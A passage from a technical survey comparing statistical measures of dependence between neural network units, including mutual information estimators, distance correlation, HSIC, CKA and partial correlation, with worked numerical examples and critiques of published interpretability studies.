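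Gao and colleagues' test on simulated gene activity is closer to the task of ranking pairs of units. The data covered 20 genes with 660 samples each. They set values to zero at various rates to imitate failed measurements, then used mutual information to predict which genes regulate each other. The new estimator gave more accurate predictions than the others. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the approach to dependence that remains after accounting for a third variable. There is still little evidence about which estimator is best for mixed data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* describes performance on such mixtures as less explored and adds them to its tests.

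### Neural estimators

Another approach trains an auxiliary neural network to predict the distribution of one variable from the other. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained such networks to predict an image from the activations of one layer of a classifier. If the auxiliary network assigns probability q(x | h) to image x given activations h, then

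I(X; H) ≥ H(X) − average of [−log q(x | h)]

The gap between the two sides depends on the quality of the auxiliary network, so a low value can mean either that the activations contain little information about the image or that the auxiliary network extracts it poorly. Nash and colleagues did not need the entropy of the images, because it was the same for every layer they compared. A researcher comparing many pairs of units would have to estimate a different entropy for each predicted unit, and the result would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound.

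Exact zeros also cause problems here. If the auxiliary network outputs a continuous density, training can raise the density at zero without limit, and the estimate diverges. Predicting the probability of an exact zero separately from the distribution of positive values solves this. Other neural estimators learn to distinguish real pairs of values from shuffled ones. The ratio they approximate stays finite at zero, but it can jump when an activation goes from zero to slightly positive, and a smooth network represents such jumps poorly. Training a network for each pair is also far slower than counting, so neural estimators are better suited to a few comparisons between whole layers.

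### When one unit determines the other

If one unit is a continuous function of another and has a continuous distribution, their mutual information is infinite, because the exact value of the second unit determines all of the infinitely many digits of the first. An estimator still returns a finite number, but that number depends on the estimator's resolution.

Suppose X is uniform on [−1, 1] and Y = |X|, and a researcher divides each range into B equal bins, where B is even. Y is equally likely to fall in any of its bins, so its binned entropy is log₂ B. Each bin of X is twice as wide as a bin of Y and covers exactly two of them, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Y. The binned mutual information is therefore

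log₂ B − 1 bits

The binned value is 2 bits with 8 bins and 4 bits with 32, although the relationship is the same. Collecting more samples does not remove this difference, because these values are already free of sampling error. The result of Kraskov's method depends instead on the number of samples, rising by about 3.3 bits for every tenfold increase.

Most pairs of units in a trained network do not have this problem, because each unit responds to many inputs and neither determines the other. But it arises when one unit duplicates another, the case that matters most for pruning. The same problem makes near-duplicates hard to compare. A jointly Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.999 shares 4.5 bits and one with 0.9999 shares 6.1 bits, though in both cases one unit predicts the other almost perfectly.

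A simple test is to repeat the estimate with twice as many bins. If the corrected value rises by about 1 bit each time the number of bins doubles, it reflects the bin width, but if it levels off, it estimates a finite quantity. The test requires bins that are not too fine for the sample, because when every sample has its own bin for each unit, the uncorrected plug-in estimate equals log₂ n (13.3 bits for 10,000 samples) even if the units are independent.

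### The dispute over information between inputs and layers

Researchers learned much of this from a dispute about estimates for whole layers. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated the mutual information between a network's input and each layer during training. They used 30 bins per neuron and a small network with tanh, a nonlinear function that levels off at −1 and 1. The estimates rose and then fell, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the network's success on new inputs to the fall, which they called "compression". In 2018, Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLUs and 100 bins and found no compression. Each side said the other's results came from the choice of estimator or nonlinear function.

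*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that the estimates could not be tracking the true quantity. In a deterministic network with tanh and continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite throughout training. With a finite dataset, it equals the entropy of the dataset, because different inputs almost always give at least slightly different activations. The network in the original experiment had 4,096 possible inputs, so the true value was always ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves flattened towards this constant.

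The binned values still reflected how tightly the activations clustered. As training brings the activations for inputs of the same class closer together, more inputs fall into the same bins and the estimate drops. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by adding random noise to each neuron, which makes the mutual information finite. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy on handwritten digits, and the mutual information fell as the activations clustered and rose as they spread apart.

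Chelombiev and colleagues measured much less compression with fixed bins than with adaptive bins in the same ReLU network. Even with adaptive bins, networks that differed only in their random initial weights could show compression, a rise in mutual information, or neither. These differences mostly cancelled out in an average over 50 networks.

Geiger's *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) compares the literature in a table of 20 entries, of which six report compression, five do not, and nine have mixed results. Geiger concludes that most of the observed compression is geometric, meaning that activations shrink or form clusters, and that results from different estimators are not directly comparable. The same caution applies to the neural estimate of Nash and colleagues, which rose and then fell during training. The fall may mean that later activations were harder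 for the auxiliary network to use, even if they retained as much information.

Studying networks with discrete activations is one way to avoid infinite values. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained quantised networks, which round each activation to one of a small set of values. The next layer receives only the rounded value, so the calculation measures information that the network has, whereas binning after the fact discards information that the network could still use. Lorenzen and colleagues found compression in the output layer in every experiment, but among hidden layers it appeared only in the last one, and only with tanh. Both sides were therefore partly right, since the original pattern was not simply a product of binning but did not hold generally.

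Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, pointed out that a finite value can still be impossible to estimate. A layer of D on/off neurons has 2ᴰ possible states. They calculated that the plug-in estimate is reliable for up to about 7 neurons with 800 samples and about 10 neurons with 10,000. In wider layers, nearly every sample can have a unique state, and the estimate approaches log₂ N, where N is the number of samples, whatever the true value. In a test with 1,000 samples of independent on/off variables, the estimates fell below the true entropy from about 7 variables onwards and eventually levelled off near 10 bits.

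They then trained 375 binary networks and focused on layers small enough to measure reliably. Compression was common, and in a large majority of the experiments the estimated mutual information ended at least 25% below its maximum. But compression was not consistently linked to accuracy on new data. The rank correlation between a layer's final mutual information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and the network's design.

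Nothnagel and Geiger also question the results for networks with 8-bit activations, because a layer of only eight such neurons has about 10¹⁹ possible states. This objection matters more for image datasets, which are samples from a much larger population, than for the synthetic task used by Lorenzen and colleagues, whose 4,096 inputs are all the inputs that exist. Even for the synthetic task, a value close to log₂ 4,096 shows only that the layer still distinguishes nearly all of the inputs.

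The limit of 7 to 10 neurons applies to the joint state of a whole layer. Two on/off units have only four joint states, so with 10,000 independent samples the bias of the plug-in estimate is about 0.00007 bits. For sparse units, the mutual information between on/off states is therefore much easier to estimate than that between full activations, and it can be used instead when the question does not depend on how strongly the units fire.

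## Distance correlation, kernel measures and vector-valued components

Mutual information can detect any form of dependence between two units, but estimating it requires bins, neighbour counts or an auxiliary network. Distance correlation and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can also detect any form of dependence, and researchers can compute them directly from differences between samples. Both also work for components that output a vector instead of a single number, such as attention heads.

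### Distance correlation

Distance correlation compares how far apart two inputs are on one unit with how far apart the same inputs are on the other. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2008), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, showed that it is zero only if the two variables are independent. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each unit, compute the distance between every two samples, aᵢⱼ = |xᵢ − xⱼ| and bᵢⱼ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|.
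2. Double-centre both tables: from each entry, subtract its row mean and its column mean, then add the mean of the whole table. Every row and column of the resulting tables A and B sums to zero.
3. Average the products of matching entries, dCov²(x, y) = (1/n²) Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ.
4. Normalise by the same quantity for each unit with itself:

dCor = √[ dCov²(x, y) / √(dCov²(x, x) × dCov²(y, y)) ]

Take x = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and y = x² = (4, 1, 0, 1, 4), for which Pearson's r is 0. The distances from the first sample to all five are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for x, and 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 for y. Double centring turns these rows into (−2.4, −0.8, 0.4, 1.2, 1.6) and (−2.24, 1.36, 1.76, 1.36, −2.24). Over all 25 entries, the average product is 0.448. The averages for x with itself and y with itself are 1.216 and 2.330, so the distance correlation is 0.52. (Some software omits the last square root and reports 0.27.)

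Five samples are too few to treat this result as a detection of dependence. The values of y can be put in 30 distinct orders, and 23 of them give a distance correlation of at least 0.52. The median over all 30 is 0.63. Sample values are positive even under independence, largely because each sample is at distance zero from itself. This usually makes the diagonal entries of both centred tables negative, so their products are positive. In the example, the diagonal products sum to 15.04 and the other products sum to −3.84. Székely and Rizzo (2010) note that the formula applies to as few as two samples, but the result is then always 1 unless a unit is constant.

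A permutation test checks whether the distance correlation is larger than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the data as for mutual information and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high as the observed one. With enough data, the test easily detects a parabolic relationship. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, its distance correlation with x² approaches 0.49 as the sample grows, while two independent uniform units typically give about 0.05 with 1,000 samples.

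For jointly normal units with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the distance correlation is 0.45, so the two scales are similar for linear relationships. Distance correlation has no sign, so ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), whose Pearson correlation is −0.47 for normal z, have a distance correlation of 0.61. Distance correlation is also less sensitive to extreme values than r. In the earlier example of 999 unrelated samples and one on which both units reach 100, r is 0.91 and the distance correlation is about 0.30. Computing distance correlation on ranks removes most of the outlier's remaining effect.

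### The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

HSIC is based on the fact that two variables are independent if and only if all bounded continuous functions of them are uncorrelated (*Self-Supervised Learning Using Nonlinear Dependence*, 2025). In the parabola example, x and y are uncorrelated, but x² and y are correlated. *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC, which combines the covariances between a family of such functions into one number.

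A kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two samples, determines the family. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²), which is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With K and L as the tables of similarities for the two units, and H as the matrix that subtracts means, the usual estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH)

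Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Like the third step of distance correlation, the formula averages products of double-centred entries, but it uses similarities in place of distances. Dividing HSIC by the geometric mean of each unit's HSIC with itself gives normalised HSIC, which lies between 0 and 1. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) includes a proof that HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent if the kernel is "characteristic", meaning that it distinguishes between any two probability distributions. Gaussian kernels have this property.

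A linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x × x′, does not. Double centring turns its entries into (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄), and the average product then factorises:

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) = cov(x, y)²

Linear HSIC is therefore the squared covariance, its normalised form is r², and both are zero for the parabola.

The bandwidth can have nearly as large an effect as the choice of kernel. For the five-point parabola, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 for both units gives a normalised HSIC of 0.42. If σ is very large, the Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one and the value approaches 0. If σ is very small, each sample resembles only its exact duplicates, and the value is 0.69 for every order of y, so a permutation test cannot detect any dependence. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between samples, but it fails for sparse units. If a unit is zero on more than about 71% of inputs,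 more than half of sample pairs have distance zero, so the median distance is also zero. Taking the median of only the nonzero distances avoids the problem.

Sejdinovic, Gretton and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, connected distance covariance to HSIC. With the kernel k(x, x′) = ½(|x| + |x′| − |x − x′|), double centring removes |x| and |x′| and leaves −½ times the centred distance, so HSIC equals a quarter of dCov². Distance correlation therefore requires no choice of bandwidth, but its kernel is unbounded, whereas a Gaussian kernel limits how much any one extreme sample can contribute.

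### Chatterjee's coefficient and the maximal information coefficient

Chatterjee's coefficient, ξ, measures how nearly one unit is a function of another. The researcher sorts the samples by x, finds the rank rᵢ of each y, and adds up the jumps between neighbours. Without ties,

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1)

If y depends closely on x, neighbours have similar ranks and ξ approaches 1, whatever the shape of the relationship. If the units are independent, ξ approaches 0. *XicorAttention* (2025) describes ξ as no harder to compute than Pearson's r.

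The coefficient needs a reasonable number of samples. *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation* (2023) points out that it is below 1 even when the two variables are identical. For five such samples without ties, it is 0.5. The version for tied values, set out in *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020), gives exactly 0 for the five-point parabola and 0.94 for a parabola with 101 evenly spaced points. The coefficient also depends on direction. In a large sample with x uniform, ξ is 1 for predicting x² from x but only 0.25 for predicting x from x², because squaring removes the sign of x. This asymmetry reflects predictability and does not show which unit influences the other.

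A larger drawback of Chatterjee's ξ is its low power, meaning that a test based on it has a low probability of detecting a dependence that exists. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) aims to improve the test's power. For 10,000 samples from jointly normal units with ρ = 0.1, ξ is only about 0.006, no larger than its standard error under independence. Pearson's r would be ten standard errors from zero, and the distance correlation would be about 0.09, compared with 0.02 for independent units.

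Reshef and colleagues proposed the maximal information coefficient (MIC) in 2011. It lays many grids over the scatter plot of two units, computes the binned mutual information for each grid, divides by the logarithm of the smaller number of bins, and keeps the largest value. The number of cells is usually limited to n⁰·⁶, or about 250 for 10,000 samples. Its proponents argued that it gives similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different shapes. Simon and Tibshirani, and separately Gorfine, Heller and Heller, found in simulations that it had less power than distance correlation. One likely reason is that the search over grids also finds high values in unrelated data, which raises the threshold for significance. Kinney and Atwal later proved that no useful coefficient can treat all shapes equally in the sense originally proposed, though others have disputed how far that result applies.

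In *Deep-testing*, Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (2026) trained a neural network to recognise dependence from scatter plots, from the values of nineteen existing measures, or from both. Their approach had the highest overall power in their simulations, ahead of tests based on any one of the nineteen measures. This supports their view that different measures capture different aspects of dependence. But their test is for continuous variables, so the result may not carry over to units with many exact zeros.

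If units are reduced to on and off, the choice of measure hardly matters, because distance correlation equals the absolute value of the phi coefficient, and normalised HSIC and the population value of ξ both equal its square. The more general measures can therefore add little for very sparse units, except through differences in activation strength when both units are active.

### Moment conditions and computation

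| Measure | Moments that must be finite | Steps per pair for n samples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Variance | n | Detects only linear dependence |
| Distance correlation | Mean | n² | Extreme values retain some influence |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel | None | n² | Depends on the bandwidth |
| Chatterjee's ξ | None | n, after sorting each unit | Low power for weak, smooth relationships |
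| MIC | None | A search over grids | Low power |

Computation often decides whether distance correlation is practical, while the moment conditions rarely matter because activations in real networks are bounded. A researcher can centre each unit's distance table once and then treat it as a long activation vector with n² entries. Computing the distance covariance for all pairs from n samples therefore takes as many multiplications as computing Pearson's r from n² samples. For GPT-2 small, computing every distance covariance from about 2,200 samples would take as much work as computing every Pearson correlation from 5 million tokens, and the distance tables would take up about 740 gigabytes if stored in full. A permutation test with 100 shuffles multiplies the work by 100.

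Sorting-based algorithms compute distance correlation between scalar units faster, but they handle each pair separately. A faster approximation to HSIC applies the same set of random cosine functions to each unit and combines the covariances between the results. With 20 functions per unit, it takes about 400 times as much computation as r, but the computation grows only in proportion to n. For a large model, it is practical to screen all pairs with a fast statistic and compute the slower ones only for a subset. A screen based on r would miss the nonlinear pairs, so the subset should include some pairs chosen at random.

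### Use on neural networks

Few published studies apply distance correlation or HSIC to pairs of single units, and most compare larger parts of a network. *CoMFLP* (2023) used distance correlation between the layers of a speech recognition model to speed up the search for layers to prune. *A Distance Correlation-Based Approach to Characterize the Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) measured the dependence between a forecasting network's activations at different time steps, and between those activations and the value to be forecast. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026) compared the layers of audio language models with recordings of brain activity. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) used HSIC to test for independence when assessing proposed circuits, which are parts of a model thought to carry out a particular task.

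*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) comes closest to the subject here. It trains image encoders whose output features pass through a ReLU, and it uses normalised HSIC to measure pairwise dependence between features. This dependence was higher in features from two existing training methods that penalise only variances and covariances than in features from its own method. Reducing the covariances evidently had not removed all the dependence, as one would expect if trained features have nonlinear relationships. The comparison is between training methods, so it does not identify which features depend on each other.

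Studies of single neurons still tend to use Pearson's r. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) selected neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as who performed an action. Pairs that responded to the same role had an average correlation of about 0.24, compared with 0.10 for pairs that responded to different roles.

### Components that output vectors

An attention head, the part of a transformer layer that gathers information from other tokens, typically works with vectors of 64 or 128 numbers. Correlating individual coordinates of two heads makes little sense because the coordinates are arbitrary. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) notes that one can rotate a head's internal coordinates without changing what it does, so heads that behave identically can have different weight matrices. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) avoids this problem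 by comparing where heads attend. It computes the cosine similarity between two heads' tables of attention scores for each prompt and averages the results. Because this measure does not subtract a mean, two heads that both attend mainly to the first token would score highly even if the rest of their attention were unrelated.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of one head's coordinates and the weighted sum of the other's that have the highest possible correlation. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found, producing one canonical correlation for each coordinate of the shorter vector. CCA treats two representations as equivalent if an invertible linear transformation turns one into the other, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the direction with the most variance.

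SVCCA reduces each representation to its highest-variance directions, keeping enough to explain a set share of the variance, such as 99%. It then runs CCA on them and averages the canonical correlations. Rotating the coordinates or rescaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the result, but stretching a single direction can, because it affects which directions SVCCA keeps.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is normalised HSIC for vectors, and *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) gives the steps for the common version with a linear kernel. If X and Y hold the two heads' activations with the column means subtracted, linear CKA equals

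‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It has the same invariances as SVCCA but weights directions by their variance, so a few massive activations can dominate it. For scalar units, it equals r². Distance correlation also extends to vectors, with straight-line distance in the first step, and it can detect nonlinear dependence that CCA, SVCCA and linear CKA miss.

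Suppose two heads each have two uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1. The heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise unrelated.

| Shared direction | CCA, average | SVCCA, 99% of variance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| The weak one | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0001 |

A weak direction may still matter to the model, since a later layer can amplify it. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* used linear CKA to compare random subsets of a layer's neurons with the whole layer, and found considerable redundancy in several versions of an image classifier. A high score shows that a subset preserves the layer's strongest directions, but the subset may lack weak ones that later layers use.

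CKA can also be used to weight the edges of a graph. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) includes a wiring diagram of GPT-2 small based on linear CKA between the heads' weight matrices, with 60 edges among 24 heads. Twelve of these heads had an annotated role, and 22 edges join two such heads. The edges describe structural similarity, not functional connectivity, because the calculation uses no activations.

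### The attention-head study's choice of SVCCA

Huang and colleagues relate small-world structure in graphs of attention heads to reasoning performance, using a variant of SVCCA for the edges. They average each head's queries, the vectors that help determine which tokens the head attends to, over each answer. They then reduce each head to the directions that explain 99% of its variance and apply CCA. Finally, they apply Fisher's transformation to each canonical correlation and add up the results, instead of averaging the correlations.

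They chose a measure based on CCA over CKA to stay close to the Pearson correlations that brain researchers usually use to connect regions, and they do not claim that it is better in general. CCA extends Pearson correlation to vectors without requiring matched coordinates, and for scalar units it gives the absolute value of r. They drop the weakest directions because this may remove noise. They use Fisher's transformation only to give more weight to strong correlations, without assuming that it stabilises sampling error.

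These reasons justify using CCA more convincingly than they justify using a sum. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum depends on the number of directions retained as well as on the strength of the correlations. This could matter a great deal with their 400 questions, because CCA finds sizeable correlations by chance unless there are many more samples than directions. For two unrelated heads with 100 retained directions each, random-matrix theory predicts canonical correlations of up to about 0.87 and a score of about 52. With 20 directions each, two unrelated heads would score about 4, and two heads whose canonical correlations were all 0.9 would score only 29.

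Two unrelated heads with many directions could therefore outrank two closely related heads with few. Because the graph keeps the 25% of pairs with the highest scores, some of its edges may reflect how varied each head's activity is. The effect would be small if all heads kept similar numbers of directions, or if all kept only a few. A researcher can check for this by shuffling the order of the questions for one head in each pair, recomputing the score, and subtracting the average shuffled score from the original.

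## Separating direct from indirect dependence, and dependence among groups

Suppose units X and Y each have a correlation of 0.8 with a unit Z and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which looks like a strong link but is due entirely to Z. A measure that uses only the values of X and Y does not distinguish this indirect link from a direct one. Pairwise measures can also miss dependence, because some relationships among three or more units do not appear in any pair.

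### Partial correlation

To take Z into account, a researcher can regress X on Z and Y on Z, then correlate the residuals, the parts of X and Y that the regressions leave unexplained. The result is the partial correlation of X and Y given Z. With a single conditioning unit, it equals

ρ_xy·z = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √((1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²))

In the example this is (0.64 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0, so the indirect link disappears. The direct link between X and Z remains, but their partial correlation given Y is 0.62, lower than their correlation of 0.8, because Y accounts for part of what they have in common.

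For many units, the precision matrix Ω, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, supplies all the partial correlations at once, each given all the other units:

partial correlation of i and j = −Ω_ij / √(Ω_ii Ω_jj)

If X, Y and Z all have variance 1, their precision matrix is

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.78 | 0 | −2.22 |
| Y | 0 | 2.78 | −2.22 |
| Z | −2.22 | −2.22 | 4.56 |

The zeros show that X and Y have no direct link.

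The sample covariance matrix has an inverse only if there are more samples than units. When there are, the standard error of a partial correlation near zero is about 1/√(n − k) for jointly normal units, where n is the number of independent samples and k is the number of conditioning units. For the 192 hidden neurons in Songdechakraiwut and Wu's digit networks, conditioning the correlation between two neurons on the other 190 would raise the standard error from 0.032 to 0.035 with 1,000 samples, but from 0.06 to 0.13 with 250.

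*Functional Network* rejected partial correlation as too hard to estimate. Its small-world experiments used networks of up to 1,500 hidden neurons, and each of its three image datasets has 10,000 test images. With 1,500 neurons and 10,000 images, the standard error of a partial correlation would have been about 0.011, compared with 0.010 for Pearson's r, so sampling noise alone was not a serious obstacle. It would be one for the 36,864 feedforward neurons of GPT-2 small, especially since tokens from one text provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

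### The graphical lasso

The graphical lasso, which Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 2008, estimates a precision matrix even when there are fewer samples than units. It chooses the Ω that maximises

log det Ω − tr(SΩ) − λ Σ |Ω_ij|, summed over i ≠ j

where S is the sample covariance matrix and det is the determinant. The first two terms measure how well Ω fits the data under a normal distribution. The last is a penalty that pulls entries towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. A larger λ gives fewer links.

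The method assumes that most pairs of units have no direct link, which is doubtful for a fully connected layer, where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. The penalty can also create false links. Given the exact correlations from the example (0.8, 0.8 and 0.64) and λ = 0.1, the graphical lasso shrinks the two direct correlations to 0.7 and the correlation between X and Y to 0.54. The path through Z would now produce a correlation of only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the method estimates a direct link between X and Y, with a partial correlation of 0.10, to make up the difference. In this example, a false link appears for every λ between 0 and 0.6, so a small nonzero entry is weak evidence of a direct link.

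A partial correlation of zero means "no direct link" only under further assumptions, regardless of the estimation method. One is that the data include every common source. If Z is missing, the partial correlation of X and Y stays at 0.64. Recording every unit can still leave out a common source, the input, because two first-layer units may respond to the same pixels.

Another assumption concerns the distribution. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (Hourican, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a missing link implies conditional independence under a Gaussian or Gaussian-copula model. In a Gaussian-copula model, each unit can have its own distribution, but rescaling each one with a suitable increasing function makes them jointly normal. Rank-based partial correlation suits this model, but post-ReLU units do not fit it, because no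 rescaling can turn a large group of identical zeros into a normal distribution.

Partial correlation also requires the relationships to be linear, which is a serious restriction in ReLU networks. Let X be standard normal, and let two units output U = ReLU(X) and V = ReLU(−X). Given X, neither unit provides further information about the other. But U − V = X, so linear regression on X leaves the same residual in both. Their partial correlation given X is therefore 1, whereas their ordinary correlation is −0.47.

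Researchers have rarely used the precision matrix on artificial networks. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, set the starting weights of recurrent networks from correlations between neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Replacing the correlation matrix with the precision matrix gave similar accuracy on three decision tasks. They conclude that direct and indirect relationships are both informative. But task accuracy doesn't show whether any particular link is direct, so the result doesn't favour either matrix as a description of the connections.

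### When recorded units determine each other

In an artificial network, some recorded units can be exact functions of others. If a researcher records a pre-activation together with all the units that feed it, its column in the activation matrix is a weighted sum of other columns. The covariance matrix is then singular, meaning it has no inverse.

This can also happen within a single layer. In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 feedforward pre-activations of a layer are all weighted sums of the same 768 numbers, so their covariance matrix has rank at most 768, however many tokens the researcher collects. The GELU is nonlinear, so the post-activations usually have a precision matrix, although the same 768 numbers still determine them. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, or using the graphical lasso, produces an estimate in either case, but for the pre-activations that estimate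 depends heavily on the constant or the penalty.

Hourican and colleagues illustrate the effect of duplicates with five variables. Two are identical copies of a variable W, and a third, the target, equals W half of the time and otherwise depends on the remaining two. The partial correlation between either copy and the target is undefined. The conditional mutual information is defined, since it does not require a matrix inverse, but it is zero because each copy adds no information about the target once the other is known. A researcher might conclude that neither copy is related to the target, although W sets the target's value half of the time.

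Near-duplicates cause a milder form of the same problem. If two units have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and 0.7 with a third, each one's partial correlation with the third is only 0.07. It is therefore best to merge or remove near-duplicates before computing partial correlations.

Conditioning on too much of the previous layer is uninformative for the same reason. A unit has no variance once all of its inputs are fixed, so any two units in a layer are conditionally independent given the whole previous layer, whatever the weights are.

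### Conditioning on a later unit creates dependence

Let x and y be independent units with equal variance, and let a later unit compute z = x + y. Once z is known, a higher x implies a lower y. Both x and y have a correlation of 0.71 with z, so their partial correlation given z is (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, even though they are independent.

Conditioning on one later unit creates less dependence between its inputs as the number of inputs grows. If z is the sum of 100 independent inputs with equal variance, the partial correlation between any two inputs x and y, given z, is about −0.01. But a precision matrix computed over several layers conditions on all the later units at once, and together these can determine x and y almost completely. Conditioning on a third unit in the same layer as x and y can also make them dependent, for example when x depends on one earlier unit, y depends on another,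 and the third unit adds those two earlier units.

Researchers know the order of computation in an artificial network, so they can test whether an earlier unit explains a correlation by conditioning on that unit alone, or on a small group of suspected sources, rather than on every recorded unit.

### Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information removes the assumption of linearity. It is the mutual information between X and Y among samples with the same value of Z, averaged over the values of Z:

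I(X; Y | Z) = H(X, Z) + H(Y, Z) − H(Z) − H(X, Y, Z)

The conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero only if X and Y are independent given Z. For jointly normal units, it follows the same formula as mutual information, with the partial correlation in place of the ordinary one. In a five-variable example from Hourican and colleagues, one variable has a non-monotonic effect on the target. Partial correlation shows no link between that variable and the target, but their conditional mutual information is 0.19 bits.

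Conditioning this way requires a lot of data. Ten on/off conditioning units have 1,024 joint states, so 10,000 samples provide fewer than ten per state on average. For a pair of on/off units, the plug-in estimate is then biased upward by about 0.07 bits, 1,024 times the bias of 0.00007 bits without conditioning. With 30 bins per unit, even two conditioning units have 900 joint states, each of which needs its own table of 900 cells. Conditioning on a whole layer this way is impossible, which is another reason to choose a few suspected sources.

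### Transfer entropy and Granger causality need a time axis

Granger causality compares two predictions of a unit's next value, one from its own past and one that also uses the past of another unit. Its usual size is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. Transfer entropy is the corresponding conditional mutual information:

TE(Y → X) = I(X at time t; past of Y | past of X)

For jointly normal signals, transfer entropy is half the Granger value. Suppose Y is random noise with variance 1, and X at each step equals 0.5 times the previous value of Y plus independent noise with variance 0.75. X's own past doesn't help predict X, so the variance of the prediction error is 1 without Y's past and 0.75 with it. The Granger value is ln(1/0.75) = 0.29, and the transfer entropy is 0.14 nats, or 0.21 bits. The correlation between X and Y at the same step is zero.

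Neither measure applies to an image classifier's activation matrix, whose rows are separate images. In a recurrent network, time step is the natural axis, because the recurrent weights carry each step's activations into the next.

In an autoregressive language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, the axis can be the token position. A unit in layer 5 can affect only units in layer 6 and above at later tokens, through attention. On a fixed text, a positive transfer entropy from a late layer to an early one must therefore come from regularities in the text or from a shared source. When the model writes the text itself, late layers do affect early ones, because each sampled token becomes the next input.

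Depth is of limited use as another axis. A component of the hidden state has one value per layer, but GPT-2 small has only 12 layers. Each layer also uses different weights, so the relationship between successive layers may change from one pair to the next.

Measuring activity over time does not remove the common-source problem. Magrans de Abril and colleagues point out that an input that reaches two neurons at different times can make one seem to influence the other. In language models, this could happen if one unit responds to an opening quotation mark immediately and another responds to it two tokens later.

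### Dependence that only a group shows

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent units that each output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let a target T be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the exclusive-or function, which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(X₁ + X₂) − 2 × ReLU(X₁ + X₂ − 1). T is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X₁, so X₁ alone carries no information about T. The same is true of X₂. Together they determine T, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. Every pair among the three is independent, so no pairwise measure, however general, would detect the relationship.

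Conditioning on a third unit can increase dependence as well as remove it. For example, I(X₁; T) can be 0 while I(X₁; T | X₂) is 1 bit. A conditional value is therefore not simply the pairwise value minus its indirect part.

Total correlation measures all the dependence in a group in a single number:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Total correlation is zero only if all the units are independent, and for two units it equals their mutual information. The exclusive-or group has a total correlation of 3 − 2 = 1 bit. For the jointly normal version of the common-source example, it is 1.47 bits, which apart from rounding is the sum of the two direct links at 0.74 bits each. Adding up all three pairwise values gives 1.85 bits, because that sum also includes the indirect link.

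Total correlation doesn't distinguish between kinds of dependence. Three identical on/off units have a total correlation of 2 bits, and the state of any one determines the other two, whereas in exclusive-or it takes two units to determine the third. The O-information, a related measure, is positive when the units mostly carry the same information and negative when most of the information is available only from several units together. It is 1 bit for the three identical units and −1 bit for exclusive-or.

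### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, separates the kinds of information that two sources carry about a target. Redundant information (R) is available from either source, unique information (U₁ or U₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (S) only from both together. These parts must satisfy

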